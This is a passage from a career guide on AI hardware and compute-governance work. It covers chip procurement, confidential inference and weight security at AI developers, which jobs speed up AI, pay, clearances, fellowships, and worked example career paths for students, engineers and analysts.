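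Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the studies of guarantee processors. Baker and colleagues name government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the American defence research agency DARPA as possible funders of the rest of the work. Chipmakers could do much of it faster, since they know their own designs, but they have little commercial reason to help outsiders check what their customers compute. They do have a reason to build secure key storage and encrypted links, because customers want to protect their models from theft. An engineer at Nvidia or AMD who gets those features into a product may do as much for verification as one who works on it full-time.

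## Hardware work inside and for safety-focused AI developers

The vaguest idea on the 2020 list was to advise safety-minded AI laboratories on hardware and help meet their hardware needs. In practice this means three jobs at an AI developer: obtaining compute, making models run efficiently on it, and protecting the model weights from theft. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, is a useful example because it calls itself a safety company, publishes detailed job descriptions, and in October 2026 filed a prospectus that describes how it gets its chips. Critics dispute the safety label, and the dispute matters here because two of the three jobs make Anthropic's models more capable.

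### Choosing and securing compute

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic says this lets it match each task to the chip that suits it best. It has also begun using AMD chips. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to take a further 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. It had already planned to add up to a million TPUs during 2026.

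A specialist comparing such offers has to estimate how much useful work each chip will do per dollar. Suppose chip A has a peak speed of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second and rents for $3 an hour, while chip B peaks at 900 trillion and rents for $2. If the developer's software reaches 40% of the peak on A but only 25% on B, A does about 19% more work per dollar. If the developer's engineers can raise B's figure to 35%, B does about 18% more work per dollar than A. The specialist therefore needs to know what those engineers could achieve on hardware they have hardly used.

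Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $542 billion or more. Other published totals range from $518 billion to $807 billion because they count different agreements, and Anthropic blacked out its own total in its prospectus, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains.

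Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI products, and SpaceX, which may receive up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic through 2029, develops the Grok models. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers could serve themselves first when chips are short, or learn about its plans from what it orders. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic gets some protection from using several kinds of chip and from a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will build and manage data centres that it will lease for $125.2 billion over five years.

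These contracts could affect safety by making it harder for a developer to pause work on new models. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters found that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the $518 billion, or would have to pay it regardless of use. Bills that large give a company a strong reason to keep releasing better models. It could stop a training run and use the chips to serve customers instead, but customers may leave for a rival's newer model. A buyer who negotiated the right to delay deliveries or resell capacity would make a pause cheaper. That may be the buyer's best opportunity to reduce risk, since the rest of the job is getting more compute.

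In August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was also hiring a team to design its own chips. NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers* reports that designing an advanced AI chip can cost about half a billion dollars, and that the company did not say when its chips would be ready. Applicants must have helped finish and ship a chip, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026).

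### Making models run on different chips

A performance engineer tries to get more computation from the chips a developer already has. Much of the work is writing kernels, which are small programs that carry out one operation on a chip. One common technique, kernel fusion, combines several operations into one kernel so the chip doesn't send data back to memory between them. If three simple operations each read and write a 10-gigabyte block of numbers, they move 60 gigabytes in total, which takes an H100 about 18 milliseconds. A fused kernel reads the block once and writes it once, which takes about 6 milliseconds.

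Anthropic's *TPU Kernel Engineer* (2025), a job advertisement updated in August 2026, lists other typical projects. Engineers adapt models to run with numbers stored in fewer bits, design the routines chips use to combine their results, and trace slow code down to individual machine instructions. They also tell researchers how a proposed change to a model would affect its speed. Engineers who work on Nvidia chips help design the model's algorithms around the next generation of hardware and try to influence what chip makers build.

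Each kind of chip needs its own version of much of this software, and the versions can differ unintentionally. In September 2025 Anthropic described three bugs that had made Claude worse during the previous weeks. A wrong setting on its TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In another case, a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, handled numbers of different precision inconsistently, which sometimes left the most likely next word out of Claude's options. The company's routine tests had not caught the problem.

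Bugs like these give performance engineers some responsibility for safety. If a developer tests a model for dangerous behaviour on one kind of chip and then serves it on another, users may get a slightly different system from the one that was tested. An engineer can compare the model's outputs on each kind of chip before release. But most of the work is about speed, and Anthropic's job advert *Performance Engineer, GPU* (2025) says the engineer's improvements will "directly enable new model capabilities".

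### Keeping thieves away from the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels based on which attackers a developer could probably keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 should stop the most capable states, even in their most determined operations. The RAND researchers thought no developer could reach level 5 yet, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

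Developers and security specialists have since tried to turn these levels into requirements. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not the most capable states. It included a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, so at one megabyte per second a thief would need more than 11 days to copy it out. Answers to users are mostly text and need far less capacity. The SL5 Task Force has worked on what the fifth level would require in practice.

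Encryption already protects weights in storage and on their way between computers. The difficulty is that a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them, and whoever controls the server can then read its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out principles for closing this gap. Confidential inference means running a model so that even the machine's operator cannot read the weights, the user's question or the answer. A typical system works like this:

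1. The developer encrypts and signs the weights before sending them to the data centre. It keeps the key on a separate server, so a copy taken from the data centre's disks is useless.
2. The server's main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the computer. The processor encrypts everything that part keeps in memory, so neither the operating system outside it nor the cloud company's staff can read it.
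3. The virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes one, with which anyone can encrypt a message to it, and keeps the one that decrypts such messages.
4. The processor takes a hash of the software in the virtual machine and signs it, together with the published key, using a secret that the manufacturer built in. The AI chip signs a similar report about itself.
5. The developer's key server checks the signatures and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it encrypts the key to the weights with the published key and sends it.
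6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them into the AI chip over an encrypted connection.
7. The user's device checks the same reports, agrees on a temporary key with the virtual machine and sends its question. Only the virtual machine can decrypt the question, and it encrypts the answer before sending it back.

Putting the published key inside the signed report stops a dishonest operator from showing the developer a genuine report from a secure machine, supplying a key of its own, and receiving the weights. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a system in which an independent service makes this check before anyone sends data. Both the model's owner and the user need the proof, and Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* notes that Anthropic's paper calls for attestation in both directions.

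The order of some steps can vary. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype, built around an H100, in which the user's device agrees on a key before checking the machine. Its builders had to write the software connecting the parts because none was available. An alternative is to prove mathematically which model produced an answer, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that this makes the model several orders of magnitude slower, whereas confidential virtual machines can run ordinary programs.

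The protection depends on hardware that attackers can sometimes reach. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, an attacker could forge the reports in step 4. The attack requires physical access to the server, so confidential inference still needs guarded buildings and trustworthy technicians. Confidential inference also fails if the approved software has a flaw, or if one employee can add a program to the approved list. It doesn't stop a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers to millions of questions.

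A design that hides users' questions from the developer also makes misuse harder to notice. The developer can run an automatic filter inside the virtual machine, but its staff can't read a suspicious conversation to check whether the filter was right. Anthropic would have to choose what the filter may report to staff, and reporting more would make the system less private.

The 2025 paper gave principles for such a system, and *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open version, calls Anthropic's contribution a high-level design. To turn that design into a system that protects a frontier model, a developer needs engineers who can check the firmware of each kind of chip, work out how to replace a failed chip without exposing the keys, and pay colleagues to attack the result. A company that uses chips from four makers has to repeat much of this work for each maker. The same attestation could help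 a developer prove claims to outsiders, as in the schemes for verifying compute use.

### Compute for researchers outside the companies

Someone who doubts that any frontier developer deserves help can support safety researchers who work elsewhere. Most of these researchers cannot pay for many chips, and few have a performance engineer. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has run a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100s that safety researchers at universities and nonprofits can apply to use for free. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has had 5,448 Nvidia chips since 2025, each about as fast as an H100. British researchers can apply for time on it. When the government announced the programme in 2023, it promised its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) priority access.

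Under the earlier assumptions about GPT-4, repeating its training would take the nonprofit's cluster about 26 years, and Isambard-AI less than five months if it did nothing else. But safety researchers seldom need to train a model from scratch. They take a model with public weights and test it, fine-tune it or study its internal workings. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each fits in the memory of two A100s, so even the nonprofit's cluster can serve dozens of such projects at once.

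Studying a model's internals creates hardware problems that commercial software does little to solve. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 80 layers, and each layer outputs 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes a number, recording all of them takes 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a million tokens. A hardware engineer might work out which numbers to keep, or let researchers analyse them on the chip so that they don't all have to be stored. Slow programs matter more to a researcher with eight chips than to a company with a million, and one such engineer at a shared cluster could save time for many projects.

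More compute does not give independent researchers access to the best models, because companies keep the weights secret. Confidential computing might eventually help by letting an outside group run its tests on a company's weights without being able to copy them. The company would still have to agree to this and allow tests that go deeper than asking the model questions.

These clusters speed up AI very little. Isambard-AI has about half a per cent of the computing power of OpenAI's site in Abilene, and only part of its time goes to AI research. The public money could as easily fund research that makes models more capable as research that makes them safer, so the people who choose the projects affect the result more than the engineers who run the machine.

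### The case for helping a frontier developer

People who join Anthropic for safety reasons usually argue that a careful developer has to be at the frontier. Its researchers need the newest models because some dangers may appear only in those, and governments and other companies pay more attention to a developer with a leading product. On this view, if Anthropic fell behind, AI would advance almost as fast, and less careful companies would set the industry's norms.

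There is some evidence for such influence. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to match its safeguards to its models' abilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading companies to publish safety policies for its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's policy was not the only influence on them.

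The critics reply that a developer at the frontier pushes it forward. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in 2022 but held it back until after ChatGPT came out, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. Anthropic now leads at least some of the time, which makes it harder to argue that the company is merely keeping up. The blogger thezvi, who follows AI safety closely, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* in the autumn of 2026 that its newest model was clearly the best available.

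Both sides can cite Anthropic's February 2026 policy change. The 2023 version of the policy committed the company to pause if its models became too advanced for its safeguards. The new version dropped that commitment, and according to the news site Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. It also argued that no single company could put some safeguards in place alone, and RAND's view of level 5 supports that argument.

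This is better evidence for the critics. Supporters had expected a careful developer to influence its rivals, but here the company changed one of its main promises because of how its rivals behaved. The company's reasoning may still be correct, since if a developer with close competitors paused alone, it might delay dangerous systems by only a few months. But someone who takes a job because of a company's promise should allow for the possibility that the company will withdraw that promise.

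The prospectus also supports this view. Thezvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic will do nothing on its own to slow down, beyond admitting independent evaluators, and that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI. He reads the company as telling investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals, and as playing down the costs it would accept for safety. Because a prospectus has to reassure investors, it may understate what the company would give up, but it is also a legal document, and investors will expect Anthropic to act on it.

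"Safety-focused" may therefore be a poor way to sort employers. A company can spend more than its competitors on safety and still build systems that it considers dangerous, and all of its hardware staff contribute to both the safety work and those systems. Asking what a particular job changes is more informative.

### Which jobs speed up AI most

Performance engineering speeds up capabilities most directly. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, an engineer who makes all of a developer's training 10% more efficient moves that developer ahead by about three weeks. At Anthropic, efficiency gains would probably do more for training and research than to make Claude cheaper for customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to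 serving customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and internal use, and compute saved on serving customers can go to research too.

Buying compute comes second. It can add far more capacity than any one engineer's code. But while chips are scarce, many of those Anthropic buys would otherwise have gone to a competitor, so buying them changes who is ahead more than how fast the field moves. The effect on the field grows over several years, because commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars give suppliers a reason to build more factories and data centres. Designing chips for Claude belongs with performance engineering, since it aims to get more computation for the same money.

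Protecting model weights speeds up AI less than other hardware work does, and it has the clearest safety benefit. It keeps dangerous models from people who would remove their safeguards, and it preserves whatever lead a careful developer has. But Nvidia also promotes one form of this protection, confidential computing, as a way for developers to put their best models in customers' own data centres. That would increase both sales and the number of places where an attacker could try to steal the weights. An engineer who cares about risk might oppose this expansion until the hardware has survived serious attacks.

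Jobs at chip makers vary just as much. An architect at Nvidia who makes the next chip 1% faster gives every customer the equivalent of about two days' growth in compute. This is less than the three weeks in the earlier example, but it reaches nearly all frontier developers, whatever their attitude to safety. Improving a step that limits production can have a larger effect. If advanced packaging were that step and an engineer raised its yield from 80% to 84%, the industry would get 5% more chips, equivalent to about 11 days' growth in compute.

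A chip maker's security engineers, by contrast, do much the same work as those who protect weights at a developer, and more companies use their designs. An engineer who made it harder to extract the secret keys from an AI chip would help protect the weights of Anthropic and its competitors, without making any of their models more capable.

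## Skills, training and ways into the work

The term "AI hardware expert" covers people who do very different work, from forecasters who may never handle a chip to engineers who design tamper-proof enclosures and may never read an export rule. The table shows what each kind of work mainly requires, with depth estimated from what the jobs involve.

| Work | Most useful knowledge | Depth needed | Typical employers |
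|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Chip specifications, data-centre power, machine learning, statistics, economics of the chip market | Enough to question a data sheet or a company's accounts | Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis, think tanks |
| Export rules for chips | Chip architecture, memory, interconnect, cloud systems, export law, policy writing | Several years of engineering to judge licences; less to brief politicians | BIS, Congress, RAND, chip makers' compliance teams |
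| Equipment, factories and imports | Lithography, etching, packaging, yields, industrial economics | Years in a factory or at a toolmaker to judge a machine; less to track supply chains | BIS, Dutch and Japanese ministries, think tanks |
| Location checks | Networking, hardware security, cryptography | Enough to build a prototype and try to break it | IAPS, Nvidia, start-ups |
| Proof of compute use | Hardware security, cryptography, networking, machine learning, signal analysis | Research level in one subject and a working knowledge of the others | Universities, RAND, TamperSec |
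| Work for AI developers | Kernels and compilers, chip design, cloud systems, hardware security | Professional level, usually after some years in industry | Anthropic, OpenAI, chip makers, cloud providers |

Hardware security skills are useful for checking chips' locations, proving compute use and protecting a developer's model weights, so people with these skills can move between these jobs fairly easily. The graduate student who investigated the 2020 list of careers leaned towards hardware security for a similar reason, and because it seemed less likely than other hardware work to speed up AI.

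Economics is easy to overlook. The hardware forecaster who replied to the student wanted more people who understood hardware costs and the cloud market, because technical experts seldom know much about either.

### How deep the knowledge has to go

Advice seems to conflict on how much expertise this work requires. 80,000 Hours' guide to technical governance says that many jobs need less expertise than people assume, and that employers in Washington often value even a bachelor's degree in computer science highly. But Grunewald's hardware review for 80,000 Hours says the scarcest expertise takes some years of studying or working with hardware to acquire.

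Both can be right because the jobs differ so much. An analyst who explains to a senator's office why the H20 was useful despite its low TPP has to understand two or three numbers on a data sheet very well. A BIS engineer who decides whether a replacement laser would help a factory make AI processors has to know how such factories run. Deep knowledge matters most where nobody else will check the answer. Other researchers will point out mistakes in a published memo, but an official who misjudges a machine in a licence application may never find out.

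Several experts told 80,000 Hours that helping engineers and policymakers understand each other is among the most useful things a person can do in this career, and it requires explaining technical details clearly. Few congressional staff could say whether 12 million TPP is a sensible limit on rented computing power, but most could discuss whether a Chinese company should be able to rent the equivalent, about 750 H100s. Some engineers dislike that a "technical" policy job can involve far more writing and talking than building.

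### What employers asked for in 2026

In 2023, 80,000 Hours was unsure whether governments were ready to hire AI hardware experts directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since advertised for them several times. Its April notice, *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026), required a year's experience as a senior technical expert in any one of several fields. These included semiconductors (including lithography, etching and packaging), lasers, AI systems and computer science, so BIS could have hired someone with no knowledge of chips.

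Applicants also had to have prepared technical analyses and advised on the technical parts of policies or guidelines. Many good chip engineers have never given such advice. But unpaid work and work outside government counted, so an engineer who had advised a think tank in the evenings might have qualified. BIS accepted applications for one week, limited CVs to two pages, and told interviewees to bring a writing sample.

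In another notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security sought several engineers at the same grade to analyse computing chips, cloud services, encryption, chip-making equipment, sensors and lasers. Nobody is an expert in all of these, so an engineer there needs to know one subject well and learn enough about the others to tell when an exporter's description is misleading.

Think tanks also tend to list hardware as one useful background among several. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) advertised a post on a three-year AI security project in *Associate Fellow*, which listed semiconductors alongside machine learning and communications technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wanted a leader for a new team on frontier AI, and estimating how much compute the leading systems need was only one of the team's subjects. IAPS came closest to seeking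 a hardware specialist in its 2025 advertisement for compute policy posts, *Researchers / Senior Researchers*. IAPS preferred technical applicants who had worked on semiconductors, AI chip design or secure data centres, but it also welcomed journalists and intelligence analysts for their investigative skills. A hardware specialist who wants a think-tank job therefore usually needs to be good at something else too, most often writing.

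For forecasting work, Epoch AI looked for people who could make numerical estimates from limited information, write code and explain their results. Remote Leaf's *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, a copy of an Epoch AI job notice, lists GPU design and manufacturing, data centres, satellite data and stock-market analysis among the backgrounds that would help. Epoch AI planned for its supply-chain researchers to work out where the world's chips are, who uses them and how their owners pay for them, which is more like investigation than engineering.

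Verification projects have few vacancies. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists one for a hardware engineer at Lucid Computing in San Francisco. The engineer would design ways for GPUs to prove what they are running, study GPU kernels and work with chip makers on security.

AI developers want some of the same skills. OpenAI advertised for a security engineer to ensure that the machines it designs start up with the right software and can prove their identity and state to other machines. Another OpenAI job involves checking whether delivered hardware and firmware match the vendor's claims. Inspectors under an international agreement would make nearly the same checks, so these jobs would be good training for verification, even though OpenAI wants the checks to protect itself.

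Export compliance is a less obvious way into the work. The chip designer Graphcore advertised a job that required direct experience of classifying hardware, software and technical data under US export rules, and a degree in engineering, supply chains, trade or a related field. The Department of Commerce asked for experience of using licence applications and product classifications to judge national security risks when it advertised an engineer's post at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. A compliance specialist at a chip maker could gain much of that experience without working for the government.

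### How much the jobs pay

Pay varies widely between these employers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, advertised a trade policy post in *Associate Fellow or Fellow* (2026). The IAPS figures come from its September notice for research on AI and national security, *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*.

| Post | Annual pay | Place |
|---|---|---|
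| CSIS, associate fellow | $70,000–80,000 | Washington |
| CSIS, fellow | $80,000–100,000 | Washington |
| IAPS, researcher | $71,000–100,000 | Remote |
| IAPS, senior researcher | $101,000–200,000 | Remote |
| Epoch AI, researcher | $100,000–160,000 | Remote |
| Epoch AI, senior researcher | $150,000–250,000 | Remote |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, engineer (GS-14) | $143,913–187,093 | Washington |

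An engineer at BIS starts on almost twice what an associate fellow at CSIS earns, so government isn't necessarily the worst-paid choice. Frontier AI companies pay technical staff much more than either employer, according to 80,000 Hours, and the gap grows with seniority.

Government pay also depends on more than the grade, so it helps to check the pay range in each notice. *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026), a February notice from BIS, advertised a post one grade lower, at GS-13, but its range went up to $197,200.

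A qualified person may have to wait months for a suitable post, even though 80,000 Hours says there are far more open roles in technical governance than people qualified to fill them. Small organisations hire in rounds, and BIS job notices may close within a week. In November 2026, IAPS, one of the main employers in compute policy, had no vacancies. Hardware engineers therefore have good reason to keep their current jobs while they look.

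### Citizenship and clearance

The BIS engineering posts are open only to US citizens who can get a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material. For the GS-15 post, the Department of Commerce also required the background investigation to be finished before the engineer could start, which may be months after the offer.

Investigators may look at an applicant's credit, finances and drug use. Engineers also have to disclose their financial interests. Someone who has spent eight years at Nvidia probably owns a lot of its shares, and might have to sell them or stay out of decisions that affect the company.

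Citizenship isn't always enough to be eligible for a federal job. *Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity) Job in Washington, DC* (2026), a BIS posting from May, advertised two positions at $102,415 to $158,322 but was open only to "status candidates", who are mostly current or former federal employees.

People who already have a security clearance can look for intelligence work through the private contractors that supply the government with engineers. 80,000 Hours also expects a clearance to open up other careers later.

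### How some people got in

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne wrote the 2024 study of location verification. Neither of their biographies in IAPS's *Compute Policy* includes a job designing chips. Brass has a degree in political science and international relations, and ran the cyber analysis team at Cynerio, a start-up that protects medical devices from hackers. Aarne has a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in data science from the University of Helsinki, and researched compute governance at Rethink Priorities before joining IAPS.

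Their method depends on signed messages and network delays, so knowing how attackers behave was probably more useful to them than knowing how to lay out a circuit. The same backgrounds would have helped much less in judging the yield of a Chinese memory factory.

Dave Banerjee took part in ARENA, which trains engineers to do AI safety research; SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors; and a summer fellowship at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. According to IAPS, he then completed its Policy Fellowship and became a researcher on its compute policy team. Short programmes like these let an employer see a person's work before hiring.

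Bill Foster took a much longer route. He spent more than 20 years as a physicist at Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory, and designed several chips for his research before entering Congress in 2008. He can therefore question Nvidia's engineers about location checks without relying on a briefing. James Petrie, the Intel firmware engineer who moved to the Future of Life Institute, is a more realistic model for most engineers because he didn't have to win an election.

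These examples show that people can enter the field from security, data science, physics and firmware, but they don't show how likely that is, because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. For each person who went from a run of fellowships to a research job, there may be several who completed the same fellowships and went back to software.

### Fellowships

A fellowship gives an engineer contacts in government, a name that officials recognise and time to write about policy. It suits people who already have the technical knowledge but lack these.

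The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, offers a fellowship for early- and mid-career technologists. It lasts ten months and pays $136,500, according to Effective Altruism, and the 2026 deadline was 27 February. Fellows work in person in New York or Washington. The Federation of American Scientists runs a shorter fellowship on AI safety policy, from November 2026 to February 2027. It is for professionals with technical knowledge but little direct experience of policy, and each fellow writes a policy memo. RAND has fellowships in technology and security policy, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a free website, Emerging Tech Policy, that describes the main institutions and how to enter them.

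A master's degree in public policy can serve a similar purpose. Danny Hernandez, the former OpenAI forecaster, suggested that someone with this degree and a background in hardware could quickly become one of the best-qualified people in the field. He said this before compute governance grew, and the degree costs one or two years of fees and lost salary. A paid fellowship is probably the better choice for an engineer who can win one.

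Fellowships don't have to lead to a permanent career change. The graduate student's model was Jake Taylor, a physicist who worked for a time in the White House science office. The student thought Taylor had done a lot to create the National Quantum Initiative, a programme worth about a billion dollars. A chip engineer could similarly spend two years at BIS and then return to industry.

### Example: a student choosing a degree

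Suppose an American student in the last year of school likes maths, is worried about AI and has to choose a degree by the spring of 2027. The student has never worked with hardware, and 80,000 Hours is unsure whether people in this position should take it up unless they find it especially exciting. So the first step is to find out, with little effort, whether the student finds hardware that exciting.

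- **January 2027.** The student picks a data centre from Epoch AI's database, notes its power and estimates how many chips it holds before looking at the published answer. This takes a weekend and costs nothing. Someone who is curious about why the two answers differ may enjoy the work, and someone who finds the exercise tedious should probably study something else.
- **Spring 2027.** The student chooses computer engineering, which covers both circuits and programming. Chip companies typically require it.
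- **Autumn 2027 to spring 2029.** The student takes the core courses, adds one in security, and writes a short public article each year about a chip or a chip rule. A student who does badly in circuits can still move to computer science at this point.
- **Summer 2029.** The student does an internship at a chip maker.
- **Summer 2030.** The student does another in Washington, at a think tank or in Congress. Having tried both, the student can judge which was more enjoyable and which went better.
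- **Summer 2031.** The student graduates and either joins a chip maker for a few years or applies for a policy fellowship.

Computer science would be the better choice for a student more drawn to forecasting or to AI models, but it makes government engineering posts harder to get. BIS accepts an engineering degree from a school with at least one accredited engineering programme. A graduate in computer science or physics usually also needs a year of supervised professional engineering or another qualification, such as a pass in an engineering examination.

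Quantum computing is probably a poor speciality for this purpose. A physicist who commented on the graduate student's post pointed out that most unusual AI chips, including those that compute with light, share much of their manufacturing technology with ordinary ones. Engineers use different methods to design, build and test quantum computers, so skills learned on them transfer less well.

A drawback of this plan is that the student would start full-time work in 2031 at the earliest. A student who wants to contribute sooner could spend the first summer on forecasting, which needs the least training.

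### Example: a chip engineer with eight years' experience

An engineer who has spent years designing memory controllers at a chip maker but has never worked on policy should probably look beyond the most junior jobs. 80,000 Hours says that people can sometimes move directly from the chip industry to a fairly senior research or policy post, especially if they have some experience of AI governance. The first few steps are a way to get that experience.

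- **January 2027.** The engineer writes a two-page answer to a question BIS put to the public in 2023: could it safely exempt sets of up to 256 AI chips that exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with the outside?
- **February 2027.** The engineer sends the answer to three think-tank analysts, asks each for half an hour of criticism and offers to check their drafts. The engineer also applies for the Council on Foreign Relations fellowship, if the deadline is again in late February.
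- **Spring 2027.** The engineer takes a six-day course on AI governance from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and watches for BIS vacancies with a two-page CV ready. The answer from January, suitably revised, can serve as the writing sample.
- **Summer 2027.** If BIS opens a draft rule for comment, the engineer submits a real comment on one technical definition in it.
- **Late 2027.** An engineer with an offer from BIS waits for the clearance and a firm starting date before resigning. One without an offer goes on advising and applies again in 2028.

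The first step is worth doing well because it uses knowledge that most policy analysts lack. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so at the limit of 1 gigabyte per second, sending a full copy from one set of chips to another would take 140 seconds. Chips usually have to combine their results after every training step, which may take only a few seconds, so the limit would make ordinary training across several sets very slow. But some training methods let each set work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. If a step takes five seconds and the sets exchange results every 500 steps, each exchange adds 140 seconds to about 42 minutes of work, a delay of less than 6%. A useful comment would explain to BIS that the limit stops ordinary training across several sets but not training with these methods, and estimate how much model quality the methods lose.

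The engineer has to rely on public information and should check the employer's rules on outside writing. An analyst who gets help from a chip maker's employee needs to know who the employer is, since the company may gain or lose sales depending on where the limit is set.

GS-13 and GS-14 posts are realistic goals for this engineer. GS-15 is probably out of reach at first because it requires licensing experience. Eight years in industry should easily satisfy the technical requirements at the lower grades, so whether BIS is interested may depend on what the engineer writes during 2027.

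### Example: a policy analyst who needs technical depth

An analyst at a London think tank has a politics degree and has written about export controls for four years. Engineers keep disagreeing about whether a proposed security feature will work, and the analyst cannot tell which of them to believe.

An analyst probably doesn't need a second degree, which would take years. They need to know enough to find the weak point in an engineer's argument, and building a small attestation demonstration is a good way to start learning.

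- **January 2027.** The analyst rents a server with an H100 that supports confidential computing, with help from a programmer friend. They send it a random number and ask for a signed report that includes the number. They then check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the software's hash with the expected value. Finally they start the machine with slightly different software and repeat the check, which should fail.
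- **February to May 2027.** The analyst takes an evening course in computer architecture or security, and spends an hour a week reading data sheets for the chips in current export rules.
- **June to September 2027.** The analyst and an engineer write a paper together on one narrow question, such as what an attestation report would show a regulator about a rented cluster. The analyst does the first draft of the technical part and the engineer corrects it.
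- **October 2027.** The analyst looks at how serious the corrections were. If they were mostly about wording, the analyst can take on harder subjects. If the engineer had to rewrite everything, the analyst should go on working with engineers as an informed partner.

Five hours with the H100 would cost less than $30 at the rental price Sastry and colleagues used, about $5.60 an hour. The most instructive part of the test is listing what the report does not prove. It shows which chip answered and which software started on the machine, but not which country the machine is in or who is paying for it. A program on the approved list may also be able to load any model its owner likes. After a weekend of this, the analyst will find it much easier to spot a proposal that relies too heavily on attestation.

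Analysts may also overestimate how much they need to learn before publishing. 80,000 Hours notes that one substantial, widely read analysis can establish someone as credible on a technical subject. A widely read analysis can also spread a mistake, so having an engineer check it first matters more than earning another qualification.

### Working outside the United States

The BIS posts are open only to American citizens, but other people can do most of the remaining work. A 2026 IAPS notice, *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, offered remote work from most countries and possible help with visas. IAPS preferred people willing to live in Washington, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and offered them higher pay. Some years earlier, Epoch looked for a computing-hardware specialist at $150,000 to $180,000 and could hire in many countries. Forecasting probably depends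 least on location, since satellite images and company accounts can be studied from anywhere.

A Dutch engineer who has worked on scanners might do better to stay in the Netherlands and work for the foreign ministry, which has to decide how to respond to the MATCH Act. Japanese and Taiwanese process engineers might likewise do better to stay and work for their economics ministries. British and German engineers are closer to the verification research in Oxford and Aachen.

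US export rules make it harder for some foreign citizens to move to an American chip maker to gain experience. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the US. A company may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa can work on some of its designs.

### Advising part-time

An engineer can help without changing jobs. 80,000 Hours suggests that people with hardware expertise offer to advise researchers and officials who already work on governance. An engineer might spend a few hours a month checking whether a draft limit makes sense or explaining why a power estimate is implausible.

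Advising policy researchers while working in hardware is the cheapest way for engineers to find out whether policy questions interest them, because they keep their salary. Advisers who only answer the question they are asked may not notice that it rests on a false assumption, so they should ask to see the whole draft. They also cannot share their employer's secrets, which are often what a researcher would most like to know.

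Some posts are part-time. In 2025, RAND would consider people who could work at least 20 hours a week on questions such as AI chips and export controls, and IAPS offered its security posts part-time on proportionally lower pay. An engineer whose employer agrees to a half-time contract could try one of these posts without leaving industry, although a chip maker may object to an employee helping to write the rules for its exports.

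### The difficulty of leaving industry

Many of these plans involve working in industry first and moving to policy later, but people may never make the move. A chip engineer's spending tends to rise with their salary, and a mortgage they could afford at Nvidia may be too expensive on a think tank salary. Companies also often pay partly in shares that employees receive over several years, so an engineer who leaves nearly always gives up some shares.

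Waiting also makes the move more expensive. Suppose an engineer takes home $200,000 a year after tax in industry and would take home $110,000 in government, a gap of $90,000. If industry pay grew by 8% a year and government pay by 3%, the gap would be about $166,000 after five years.

According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect to find it hard to leave can guard against this by saving more than usual while they earn a lot, donating everything above a fixed amount, and spending time with people who will help them live up to their values. Saving is the most useful of these for someone who plans to move. If the engineer in the example lived on $110,000 from the start, they would save $180,000 in two years, enough to live on for about 20 months if the first policy job fell through. They also wouldn't have to cut their spending when they moved.

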